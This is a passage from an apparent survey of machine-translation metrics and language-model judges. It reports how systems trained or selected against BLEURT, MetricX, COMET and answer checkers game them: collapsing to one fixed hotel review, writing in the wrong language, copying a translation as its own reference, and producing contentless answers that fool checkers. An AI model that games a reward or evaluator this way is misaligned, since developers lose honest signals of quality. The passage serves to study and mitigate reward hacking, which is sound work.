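The first half of this explanation is convincing, but the second doesn't account for the difference between translation directions. The German-English system trained on the same collection, with the same reviews in English, yet its BLEURT score stopped rising after 100 steps and nothing collapsed. In the English-German direction, the score kept rising for 5,750 steps. BLEURT is probably less reliable in German than in English, perhaps because it learned from fewer German ratings, though Yan and colleagues didn't test this.

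For BARTScore, the cause seems to be that a metric based on probability favours text that is easy to predict. After ten repetitions of *Mallorca!*, the next one is almost certain. When a version of BARTScore measured only how probable the reference is given the candidate, some endings could be added to a correct translation without lowering its score. ROUGE recall likewise doesn't penalise surplus words.

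### Two remedies for the collapse

Yan and colleagues tried two ways to repair the English-German system. One was to mix minimum risk training with likelihood training, as Paulus and colleagues had done for summaries. When the BLEURT term had 40% or 60% of the weight, BLEU and BERTScore held steady, and scores on the metrics trained on human ratings still rose.

The other fix was to combine BLEURT with a second metric. Adding BERTScore or COMET stopped the collapse, and adding COMET raised the COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. The combination works because the two metrics don't share the flaw. As the table shows, training on BLEURT alone drives the COMET score far below zero, so the hotel review lowers the COMET score more than it raises the BLEURT score.

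They also measured the entropy of the outputs, which is higher when fewer outputs repeat. For 3,003 sentences the maximum is log₂ 3,003, or 11.55. The system trained on BLEURT alone had an entropy of 6.58, equivalent to picking uniformly at random from about 96 sentences. Both combinations reached 11.55, so nearly every output was different.

This shows that the universal translations were gone, but not that the translations were better. The 14.5% gain is on COMET, which was part of the reward, and on UniTE, which starts from the same pretrained network and agrees closely with COMET. If the two share a flaw, training on one would raise both scores. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect flaws that all the metrics share.

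### When training on BLEURT did no visible harm

Shu and colleagues had already asked whether training on BLEURT produces better translations or only meaningless text that scores well. They started from ordinary translation systems for German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. For each sentence, the system generated ten candidates, and training raised the probability of the best-scoring candidate relative to the worst-scoring one. They ran this training once with BLEURT scores and once with scores from a version of BLEU suited to single sentences.

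| Source language | BLEU before | BLEU after BLEURT training | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

The Russian system's BLEURT score rose by 0.069. This is an 80% increase, but the percentage is misleading because the starting value was close to zero and this version of BLEURT has no fixed range. The gain is smaller than the score difference between *Curry* and *Bryant* in the example above. Averages over 2,000 sentences are much steadier than single scores, so the gain is probably real, but it may not be large enough for a reader to notice.

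Crowd workers then compared translations from German, Russian and Japanese on adequacy (whether the meaning is right), fluency and coverage (whether anything is missing). Each cell gives the share of comparisons the first system won, then the share it lost. The rest were ties.

| Comparison | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-trained against original | 24% / 22% | 21% / 21% | 23% / 17% |
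| BLEU-trained against original | 26% / 16% | 21% / 17% | 22% / 16% |
| BLEURT-trained against BLEU-trained | 27% / 23% | 23% / 23% | 25% / 22% |

Shu and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that BLEURT training tends to improve adequacy and coverage. Each row of their results covers at most 150 sentences, so the six-point lead in coverage amounts to about nine sentences and could easily be chance. On adequacy, the BLEU-trained system had the larger lead over the original, although the BLEURT-trained one did slightly better when workers compared the two directly. The workers judged mainly by the reference and could ignore the source.

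The result is still good evidence against a collapse. On Japanese, BLEU fell by eight points, but workers preferred the BLEURT-trained system for adequacy 26% of the time and the original 29% of the time, and they slightly favored the BLEURT-trained system on fluency and coverage. Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while BLEU had fallen. They thought 25 were better than before, ten about the same and five worse. In one, *modern scientific breakthroughs* had become *the latest scientific breakthroughs*, which is closer in meaning to the reference's *recent scientific achievements*.

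Shu and colleagues' experiments agree with those of Yan and colleagues more than the papers' titles suggest. All of Shu and colleagues' systems translate into English, and Yan and colleagues also found BLEURT fairly safe to train on in that direction.

### How human preference changes under rising pressure

A single training run can't show whether a metric would have failed if the model had been optimised more strongly against it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) varied the strength of optimisation in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. They trained a reward model on people's choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post, then trained summarisers to maximise its scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

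When the penalty was strong, people liked the summaries better than before. As it weakened, the reward model predicted further improvement, but people's preference for the summaries fell. Eventually, higher scores went with summaries that people liked less.

They also compared the reward model with ROUGE by drawing more and more summaries for each post and keeping the one that each metric scored highest. People's preference for the chosen summaries peaked earlier with ROUGE, and at a clearly lower level. Both metrics therefore stopped being useful when optimised far enough, but the learned reward tolerated more optimisation than ROUGE.

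### Reinforcement learning on COMET-type rewards

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same idea to large language models that translate. *R1-T1* (2025) uses COMET as a reward to train a model that reasons before it translates, but warns that such a continuous score may make training unstable. *DeepTrans* (2025) argues that COMET is poorly calibrated as a training goal and works badly on literary texts.

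Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, trained a model on COMET-type scores alone and saw BLEU fall rapidly while the reward stayed high. They attribute this to vague paraphrases and to words copied from the source. After they added BLEU to the reward, BLEU and COMET rose together.

That fixes the symptom, but both scores were part of the reward, so their agreement isn't independent evidence of quality. A fall in BLEU is hard to interpret without human ratings, as Shu and colleagues' Japanese results and Freitag and colleagues' German results show. A fall to zero, as with the hotel review, is much clearer evidence of failure.

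Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, give the most detailed account of what goes wrong. They wanted to improve translation between languages with few translated texts, so they trained a model called LLaMAX with MetricX, a metric that needs no reference. MetricX is another network trained on human ratings, and its scores run from −25 to 0. They then added two further scores. In the table, BLEU uses word pieces instead of words. xCOMET, a relative of COMET, runs from 0 to 100 and gives the lowest score to any output in the wrong language. The last two columns are averages for translation into the study's main test languages.

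| Reward | Output in wrong language | Average length (word pieces) | BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 18.8 | 69.5 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.7 | 73.0 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 20.9 | 72.4 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62 | – | – |

MetricX can't detect whether a translation is in the requested language. For one English sentence that should have been translated into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase −3.08, both close to the maximum. Without its language penalty, xCOMET gave the Korean version 97.9. The model trained on MetricX alone exploited this weakness by writing over 90% of its output in the wrong language.

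A language check solved that problem, but with the check in place, the model added content that the source didn't contain. It had the highest xCOMET score in the table, so a developer who looked only at xCOMET would have chosen it, even though its BLEU score was lower than before training.

The third score compares the words of the source and the translation by learned similarity and counts how many have a counterpart. Because it is an F1, extra and missing words both lower it. Training on it brought the length of the translations close to that of the references and raised BLEU above its original value. It also introduced a loophole, because a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly. Liu and colleagues therefore remove words in the wrong language before computing the score.

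People confirmed that the final version was better than the original model. On Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the final version 42% of the time and the original 24%, and called the other 34% ties. On English to Kannada, they preferred the final version 51% of the time and the original 10%.

In the strangest failure, a much smaller model in an early experiment wrote its translation, then a label such as "Chinese translation", then the same translation again. MetricX takes a single string as input, with the candidate followed by an optional reference. The second copy stood where the reference would be, so the metric compared the translation with itself. The small model did this every time, but the larger ones never did.

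*MO-GRPO* (2025) also reports wrong-language output, with a different reward. In a task of translating into Chinese, training a Llama model on two rewards at once raised the share of non-Chinese output from 14.7% to 68.7%. A penalty for non-Chinese text reduced it to 1.2%. The paper's own training method, which is designed for several rewards, reduced it to 5.6% without the penalty.

Training on learned metrics can also work with fewer safeguards. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained two sizes of NLLB, a dedicated translation system, to translate from English into 13 languages. Their reward was the average of COMETKiwi and LaBSE, a network that compares the meaning of whole sentences across languages. Scores on chrF++, an overlap metric based mainly on character sequences, which was not part of the reward, rose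 for all 13 languages and both sizes, by up to 5 points on a 100-point scale.

The largest gain was for Traditional Chinese, where the original system tended to confuse the two Chinese scripts, so some of the gain may come from using the right characters. In a small study covering four languages, people noticed the large gains but not the small ones. For Yoruba, the larger model gained only 0.12 points on chrF++ and lost slightly on another version of COMET. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspect that the model was exploiting the reward. COMETKiwi was also worse than LaBSE at ranking Yoruba translations of known quality. As with BLEURT in German, the suspected failure occurred in a language that the metric handles less well.

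### Old failures and new ones

Some of these failures closely resemble those of overlap metrics. The extra content in Liu and colleagues' second model is padding, like the surplus words that raise scores under a recall-heavy Meteor. *Mallorca!* is repetition, which BLEU's clipping would stop. The hotel review works like *A man is playing*, the fixed caption that Caglayan and colleagues found for videos.

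The fixed caption gets its score from words that occur in the references, so the trick works less well where the references vary more. The hotel review has nothing in common with *123* or with a wish for sunshine, so varying the references would not lower its score in the same way. An overlap metric with a human reference in the right language would catch fluent text that is unrelated to the input, a translation into the wrong language, and a candidate that supplies its own reference.

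This is why adding an overlap metric to the reward can work so well, even though it measures quality less accurately than a learned metric. Suppose a decent translation scores 0.70 on BLEURT and 0.30 on BLEU, while the hotel review scores 0.87 and 0. The review scores higher on BLEURT alone, but the translation has the higher average, 0.50 to 0.44.

The overlap metric also reintroduces a bias towards the reference's wording. It requires a reference for every training sentence, so it cannot be used for the languages that Liu and colleagues most wanted to improve.

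## Choosing outputs with a metric, then scoring them with it

A developer can also raise a system's score on a metric without any training, by using the metric to choose among many candidates for the same sentence. This doesn't change what the system can write, but hundreds of candidates usually include a few that the metric overrates, and those are more likely to be chosen.

### Reranking and minimum Bayes risk decoding

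Reranking is the simpler way to choose an output. A metric that needs no reference scores each candidate against the source text, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. BLEURT can't do this because it needs a reference, and a system in normal use has no human translation to compare with.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding solves this by using the system's own candidates as references. If H is the set of candidates and u(h, y) is the metric's score for h when y serves as the reference, the system outputs

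$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in H}\; \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{y \in H} u(h, y)$$

The developer chooses the candidate that is most similar, on average, to the system's other candidates. This average is a substitute for the one the developer would really want, which is the average similarity to all the translations that people might write. "Risk" means expected loss, as in minimum risk training, but here the developer lowers it by choosing an output instead of adjusting weights.

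Suppose a system writes three candidate translations of a sentence about two men in a boat. The scores are invented, and each candidate's average leaves out its comparison with itself, which would add the same amount to all three.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: *Two men are fishing from a small boat* | – | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| B: *Two people fish from a little boat* | 0.70 | – | 0.78 | 0.74 |
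| C: *Three men are fishing from a little boat* | 0.80 | 0.78 | – | 0.79 |

Candidate C wins because it shares some wording with each of the others, although it is the only one with the wrong number. If the metric subtracted another 0.20 whenever the numbers differed, C's average would drop to 0.59 and A would win with 0.65. A majority of correct candidates therefore helps only if the metric gives enough weight to what they have in common.

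### Experts rate translations chosen with BLEURT

*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to use neural metrics for MBR decoding. For each sentence, the system sampled 1,000 candidate translations and made a million BLEURT comparisons between them. Professional translators then marked the errors in the chosen translations. A major error counted 5 points, a minor error 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1, so a lower score is better.

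The table shows results for translation from English into German. Beam search, the usual method, looks for the translation to which the system assigns the highest probability. YiSi compares word vectors, much as BERTScore does. The BLEURT column uses version 0.2.

| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
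| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |

Choosing outputs with BLEURT improved the translations. With version 0.2, the error score fell significantly compared with beam search, while BLEU fell by almost nine points. Major errors from terminology that didn't suit the context dropped from 151 to 98, and major omissions from 18 to 7. From German into English, the error score fell from 0.35 to 0.27, a smaller gain that the researchers don't describe as significant.

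But BLEURT also exaggerated the improvement. It scored the translations chosen with version 0.2 higher than the human translation, 79.0 against 75.6, although the experts gave them an error score more than four times that of the human translation. The gain in BLEURT score was therefore partly real and partly a result of using BLEURT to choose the translations.

Choosing with BLEURT also reduced the pressure towards the usual wording. The system rated the translations chosen with BLEU or YiSi about as probable as the beam search output, but it rated those chosen with BLEURT far less probable, and they shared little wording with the others.

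### When choosing makes translations worse

The same procedure failed when Freitag and colleagues tried it with a weaker system, a network of 93 million weights instead of 375 million. They had professional translators rate the results from 0 to 6.

| System and method | BLEU | BLEURT | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 4.47 |
| Large, MBR with BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 4.67 |
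| Small, beam search | 32.2 | 69.7 | 4.31 |
| Small, MBR with BLEURT | 21.8 | 70.5 | 3.55 |

On the small system, BLEURT rose slightly, but the experts' rating fell by three quarters of a point. The small system's candidates hurt results most when they were the pool to choose from. BLEURT was 76.2 when the small system supplied only the references and the large system supplied the pool, compared with 73.0 when the roles were reversed.

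Reranking lowered expert ratings even with the large system. Freitag and colleagues used two versions of COMET-QE, a form of COMET that needs no reference, to choose from the same kind of candidate list. Choosing with the 2021 version raised that version's score from 10.9 for beam search to 12.8, above the 11.4 for a human translation, but the experts' rating fell from 4.47 to 3.44. With the 2020 version, the rating fell to 4.05. Some of the chosen sentences were unrelated to the source.

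The researchers suggest that MBR decoding has a safeguard that reranking lacks, because an unrelated sentence resembles few of the other candidates and so gets a low average score. But this works only if the metric gives unrelated sentences low scores. The hotel review from the previous section scored well on BLEURT against almost any reference, so comparing it with more candidates would not have lowered its average much.

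### Wrong numbers and names

MBR decoding can also reveal a metric's weaknesses. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) generated 100 candidates per sentence with German-English and English-German systems, then examined the translations selected using COMET. In one German source sentence, the musician Green left his band in 1970. Decoding with COMET selected a smooth translation that gave the year as 1980, while decoding with the overlap metric chrF++ selected a clumsier one with the correct year. Another translation selected with COMET misspelled the name of the Algerian president Tebboune as *Tebboene*.

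They counted such errors by comparing the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and the personal names with those in a human reference. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Method | Numbers, into English | Numbers, into German | Names, into English | Names, into German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
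| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET, 2020 version | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET, 2021 version | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| MBR with COMET 2020, retrained | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

A correct translation can score below 100% because the program treats *3 pm* and *15:00* as different, so Amrhein and Sennrich checked the mismatched numbers by hand. The share of numbers that were really wrong was 4.4% for BLEU, 4.6% for chrF++, 7.2% for the older COMET and 16.6% for the newer one. The newer version was trained on experts' error annotations, so better human data didn't remove the weakness.

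COMET usually penalizes a wrong number, but too lightly. In an earlier WMT test, it mostly gave a correct translation a higher score than the same translation with its numbers swapped. When Amrhein and Sennrich changed one digit in a human translation, the average COMET score fell by only 0.024 in English and 0.011 in German, while replacing a random noun with another lowered the score by more than 0.3. The scores of two correct human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, so a small advantage in wording can outweigh a wrong date, as in the example with the three men.

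Beam search rarely produces such errors, so this weakness does less harm when COMET scores ordinary output. Random sampling produces more wrong numbers, and using COMET to choose among the samples does not filter them out.

Amrhein and Sennrich then tried to repair COMET. They added about 61,000 translations with altered numbers or names to some 640,000 original training examples, and subtracted a fixed penalty from the human rating of each altered translation. With the largest penalty, COMET became more sensitive to several kinds of wrong numbers and names than to wrong nouns, but changing a single digit still lowered the score only slightly. For the chosen translations, every figure improved (last row of the table), but in each column at least one overlap metric still did better.

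The retrained metrics' average correlation with human ratings of whole systems stayed within 0.006 of the original's. A standard validation study would therefore hardly distinguish them from the faulty original, just as it hardly distinguished CIDEr from CIDEr-D. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the pretrained network COMET is built on represents different numbers in very similar ways, which further training may not easily undo.

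### What a held-out metric can show

To tell gaming from improvement, a developer can compare the gain on the metric used to choose outputs with the gains on held-out metrics and in human ratings. Held-out metrics are cheaper than human ratings, but they can fail to reveal gaming or wrongly suggest it when the outputs have improved.

An overlap metric may miss a real improvement. In Freitag and colleagues' experiments, MBR decoding with BLEURT lowered BLEU by similar amounts on both systems, 8.9 points on the large one and 10.4 on the small one. Yet the experts liked the large system's new translations better and the small system's much less.

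A second learned metric may confirm an improvement that isn't there. Suppose the score used for choosing is m = q + e, where q is quality and e is the metric's error, and a held-out metric gives m′ = q + e′. Assume also that both scores vary equally, that the errors are unrelated to quality and that all the quantities are normally distributed. If choosing raises m by an amount g, the expected gains in the held-out score and in quality are

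$$\Delta m' = \frac{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Cov}(e, e')}{\text{Var}(m)}\; g, \qquad \Delta q = \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(m)}\; g$$

The first fraction is the correlation between the two metrics. If it is 0.75 and the score used for choosing rises by 4 points, the held-out score rises by 3. If the metrics agree only because both measure quality, quality also rises by 3. If a third of their agreement comes from shared errors, quality rises by only 2, but both scores rise by the same amounts as in the first case, so the scores alone can't distinguish the two cases.

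*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT on single sentences. Most learned metrics for translation have similar designs and were trained on similar ratings, so they are likely to share errors. Pombal and colleagues use the term "metric interference" for any case in which a metric influences a system's output and the same metric, or a related one, then scores it.

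They measured the effect with Tower-v2, a language model for translation, which generated 20 candidate translations of each sentence. These results are for translation from English into Chinese. The baseline takes the most probable word at each step. This version of MetricX measures errors, so lower scores are better.

| Method | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
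| Baseline | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| MBR with BLEU | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 86.82 | 1.43 |
| MBR with COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 1.29 |

COMET and BLEURT scores were each highest for the translations chosen with that metric. Both sets also improved on xCOMET and MetricX, which a developer might take as independent confirmation, while BLEU fell by more than four points. COMET and BLEURT scores conflicted on each other's selections here, but in the three other translation directions tested, choosing with either one improved scores on all the learned metrics.

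The distortion is clearer in single sentences. When choosing with COMET left a sentence's chrF score unchanged, its COMET score still rose by almost 2 points on average. Pombal and colleagues cite an estimate that when two ordinary systems differ by that much in COMET, people prefer the higher-scoring one 95% of the time. Choosing with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less. COMET scores similarly did not match human ratings for a larger Tower-v2 system that had used COMET to choose its output.

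Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) call the problem metric bias in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They found that learned metrics overestimate the quality of translations chosen by MBR decoding, compared with human ratings. Choosing translations with one metric also raised their scores on related metrics, while their scores on overlap metrics fell.

### Ensembles and corrected scores

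Kovacs and colleagues proposed choosing with several metrics at once, an approach that agreed better with human judgments than using a single metric. A candidate then needs a high average score, so one metric's mistake is less likely to decide the outcome. If k metrics have errors of equal variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right)$$

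With four metrics and independent errors, this is 0.25σ². With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, it is 0.625σ², and adding more metrics cannot bring it below 0.5σ². An ensemble also leaves fewer metrics to hold out as checks, which makes human ratings more necessary.

Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the scores instead of the choice. Their method, MintAdjust, learns to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics, using translations that were not chosen with any metric. For a system that chose its outputs with COMET, it then uses these predictions in place of the actual COMET scores. If choosing with COMET raised a translation's COMET score but barely changed its other scores, the corrected score barely rises either. The correction is incomplete because scores on the other learned metrics are inflated too.

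They tested it on the 2024 WMT competition, in which a Tower-v2 system had used COMET for MBR decoding. The system came first in all 11 language pairs on the automatic metrics, but not in the human ratings. The organisers had ranked the systems with versions of MetricX and COMETKiwi, so scoring with metrics other than COMET didn't solve the problem.

The next table compares how well each method placed the Tower-v2 system against its rivals. The measure, soft pairwise accuracy, uses two p-values for each pair of systems, one from the human ratings and one from the metric, and averages

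$$1 - \left|\,p^{\text{human}} - p^{\text{metric}}\right|$$

It is 1 when the metric ranks the systems as people do and with the same confidence.

| Method | All rivals | Strongest rivals only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MintAdjust's advantage over uncorrected COMET is only 0.0001 against all rivals and 0.007 against the strongest. The two held-out learned metrics did no better than COMET, the metric that had chosen the translations. chrF, the overlap metric, did much worse. Against the strongest rivals, it scored below 0.5, while a metric that always answered 0.5, meaning no evidence either way, would score at least 0.5. chrF probably ranked the Tower-v2 system too low because translations chosen with COMET tend to use less common wording.

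The choice of metrics made more difference than the correction. MintAdjust's accuracy against all rivals rose to 0.851 when it used only metrics that compare the candidate with a reference. But a plain average of the same metrics, rescaled sentence by sentence, reached 0.846.

### The WMT competitions of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the WMT organisers warned of inflated scores and named reranking and MBR decoding as likely causes. They didn't try to estimate how much each system had gained. Instead, they replaced the automatic ranking with human ratings for about half of the language pairs. Another 15 pairs, in a new multilingual section, got only automatic scores, so an inflated result there would have gone uncorrected.

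Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead from Shy-hunyuan-MT in the human ratings. Kocmi and colleagues name Gemini the best system overall and a winner in 14 language pairs. Human translations were in the top group in only six of the 15 pairs, so a system that scores above a human reference isn't necessarily gaming the metric.

The organisers also supplied COMETKiwi scores with most of the recommended training data, so entrants can filter out poor translations before training. Filtering is a weaker form of interference than choosing outputs. Pombal and colleagues trained a small language model on 80,000 sentence pairs picked from a pool of 10 million, either at random or by a metric. Picking with COMETKiwi raised BLEU from 21.7 to 26.2 and improved every other metric too, so the benefit was probably real. But the model trained on data picked with xCOMET scored best on xCOMET, and the one trained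 on data picked with MetricX scored best on MetricX, so these scores can't show which filter is best.

Translation systems were still choosing among candidates in 2026. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry for all 23 translation directions. A language model writes a series of candidates for each passage, prompted to refine them as it goes. Language models then compare the candidates two at a time, and the candidate with the most wins becomes the output. On the 2025 test data, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately.

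References may also have become a new source of interference. According to WMT, the references in the 2026 metrics competition, where available, were machine translations that people had corrected or that a program had selected and reviewed. If a learned metric helps select the reference, output chosen with a related metric is likely to resemble that reference, so even an overlap metric is no longer an independent check.

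## Language-model judges and answer checkers

The language models that compared candidate translations for the 2026 WMT entry were judges. A judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to grade or compare texts, and it needs neither a reference nor a list of synonyms. An answer checker decides only whether a model's final answer, usually in mathematics or science, equals a known correct answer. Both can accept far more wordings than a synonym list, and developers use both to assign rewards in training.

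### How judges and checkers reach a verdict

A judge that compares two answers receives the question, both answers and written criteria. *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces a typical set of instructions. The judge must consider qualities such as relevance, accuracy and level of detail, ignore the order and length of the answers, and give a short explanation followed by a verdict, which may be a tie. Other judges grade each answer, for example from 0 to 9.

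A judge can also apply a rubric, a checklist written for one particular question. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here s is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and w is the criterion's weight.

Answer checkers can be strict or lenient. The strict kind, a rule-based checker, is a program that extracts the final answer and uses handwritten rules to decide whether it equals the reference answer. The lenient kind, a model-based checker, uses a language model to decide whether the two answers are equivalent.

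### Correct answers that rules reject

The most direct comparison of strict and lenient checking under training comes from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. One of their problems has two acute angles, with sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10, and asks for β. It follows that cos α = 2√5/5 and cos(α − β) = 3√10/10, so

$$\sin\beta = \sin\alpha\cos(\alpha-\beta) - \cos\alpha\sin(\alpha-\beta) = \frac{3\sqrt{50}}{50} + \frac{2\sqrt{50}}{50} = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}$$

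The reference answer was π/4. A model answered 45°, which is the same angle, but a rule-based checker rejected it. A language model used as a checker converted degrees to radians and accepted it.

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on a strong model's answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. The simplest, which mostly compares strings, rejected 14% of the correct answers on average. The two that can interpret mathematical notation rejected 7% to 8%. On a dataset with more varied answers, from fields such as physics and finance, the three checkers rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. At least 98% of the answers they accepted were correct. According to *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), even a good rule-based checker can fail on unusual formatting or on problems with several answers.

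The next table shows how model-based checkers judged the mathematics answers that the best rules did not accept. GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts, which closely matched those of human annotators on 1,000 examples (kappa 0.93).

| Checker | Share of correct answers it accepted | Share of accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model, off the shelf | 49% | 68% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier (same model, fine-tuned for checking) | 62% | 73% |
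| xVerify-3B | 78% | 90% |
| general-verifier | 86% | 90% |

These are the difficult cases, so the figures understate the checkers' overall accuracy. Huang and colleagues combined the checkers with rules, using the model to check only the answers that the rules reject. On one dataset, DeepScaleR, the rules alone accepted 93.5% of correct answers. Adding the off-the-shelf model raised this to 96.8%, while the share of accepted answers that were correct fell only from 99.5% to 98.6%.

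### Training against strict and lenient checkers

Missed matches do more damage here than in translation. Suppose training makes answers with above-average scores more probable, and a model answers the angle problem eight times. It writes 45° four times, π/4 once and a wrong answer three times. Under the rules, only π/4 earns a reward, while a lenient checker would reward all five correct answers. Training with the rules may teach the model to write π/4 more often, which is harmless, but it also discourages the correct reasoning behind the four 45° answers.

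Huang and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion weights on three datasets. The first two columns show its average score on six mathematics tests, and the third shows its score on a science test. Each score after training is the highest that the run reached.

| Checker used in training | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
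| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then R1-Distill-Verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Lenient checking with a good second checker beat the rules on every dataset, and the gain was largest where the rules rejected the most correct answers. On DeepScaleR, the off-the-shelf model did slightly better still, scoring 57.3. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise reports that a strong model-based checker matters more when answers are harder to verify.

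R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate on fixed data than the off-the-shelf model it came from, but that accuracy didn't predict how it would fail during training. After about 450 training steps on DeepScaleR, the rewards it gave the model being trained rose sharply, while GPT-4o's rewards for the same model fell steeply. Language-model judges and checkers have given high scores to answers with no real content, both in this experiment and in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).

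As with overlap metrics, a fixed test set can easily miss such a weakness, because answers that exploit it may be too rare before training to appear in the set.

General-verifier accepted more correct wordings than R1-Distill-Verifier and gave much better results, so leniency alone doesn't explain the failure. The type of checker may matter more. xVerify-3B gives its verdict directly, without writing out its reasoning. When Huang and colleagues used it to train a model, the rewards it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They also tested the checkers on 13 kinds of deceptive answer. Across six representative kinds, xVerify-3B accepted at most 1.1% of any one kind, while general-verifier accepted up to 28.5%. The off-the-shelf model was also easy to deceive, and Huang and colleagues suspect that it held up in training only because the model being trained was too weak to exploit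 it.

Fine-tuning can make a checker easier or harder to fool, depending on the training examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers raised R1-Distill-Verifier's acceptance of one kind of deceptive answer from 21.7% to 35.0%. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes checkers fine-tuned on data that included the kinds of answer that had fooled earlier checkers. It reports that they resisted such answers better than any other checker tested. This training may not protect against new exploits.

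### Length and style

Judges of open-ended text have no correct answer to compare it with, so other features of the text can influence them more. The best-known case is AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark in which a judge based on GPT-4 compares a chatbot's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model. The chatbot's score is its win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model for concise or detailed answers. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% against the model's normal answers, and the detailed ones had a win rate of 64.3%.

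They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the probability that the chatbot wins:

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(a + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} + d\right)$$

Here a is the chatbot's quality relative to the baseline, Δ is the difference in length, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and d adjusts for the difficulty of the request. The corrected win rate leaves out the length term. Suppose a is −0.4, φ is 1, d is 0 and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The judge would choose it 59% of the time, but the corrected win rate would be 40%.

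The correction narrowed the gap in win rate between concise and detailed answers, to 41.9% versus 51.6%. It also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. But *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate still varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested.

More recent judges differ widely in how much they prefer longer answers, and many have a stronger preference for formatting. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five judges on pairs of answers designed so that the right verdict was a tie. In one set, one answer was almost three times as long as the other. In another, both answers had the same content, but one used formatting such as headings and lists and the other was plain prose. The table shows how many percentage points more often each judge chose the longer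 or formatted answer than the alternative.

| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +44 | +40 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +10 |

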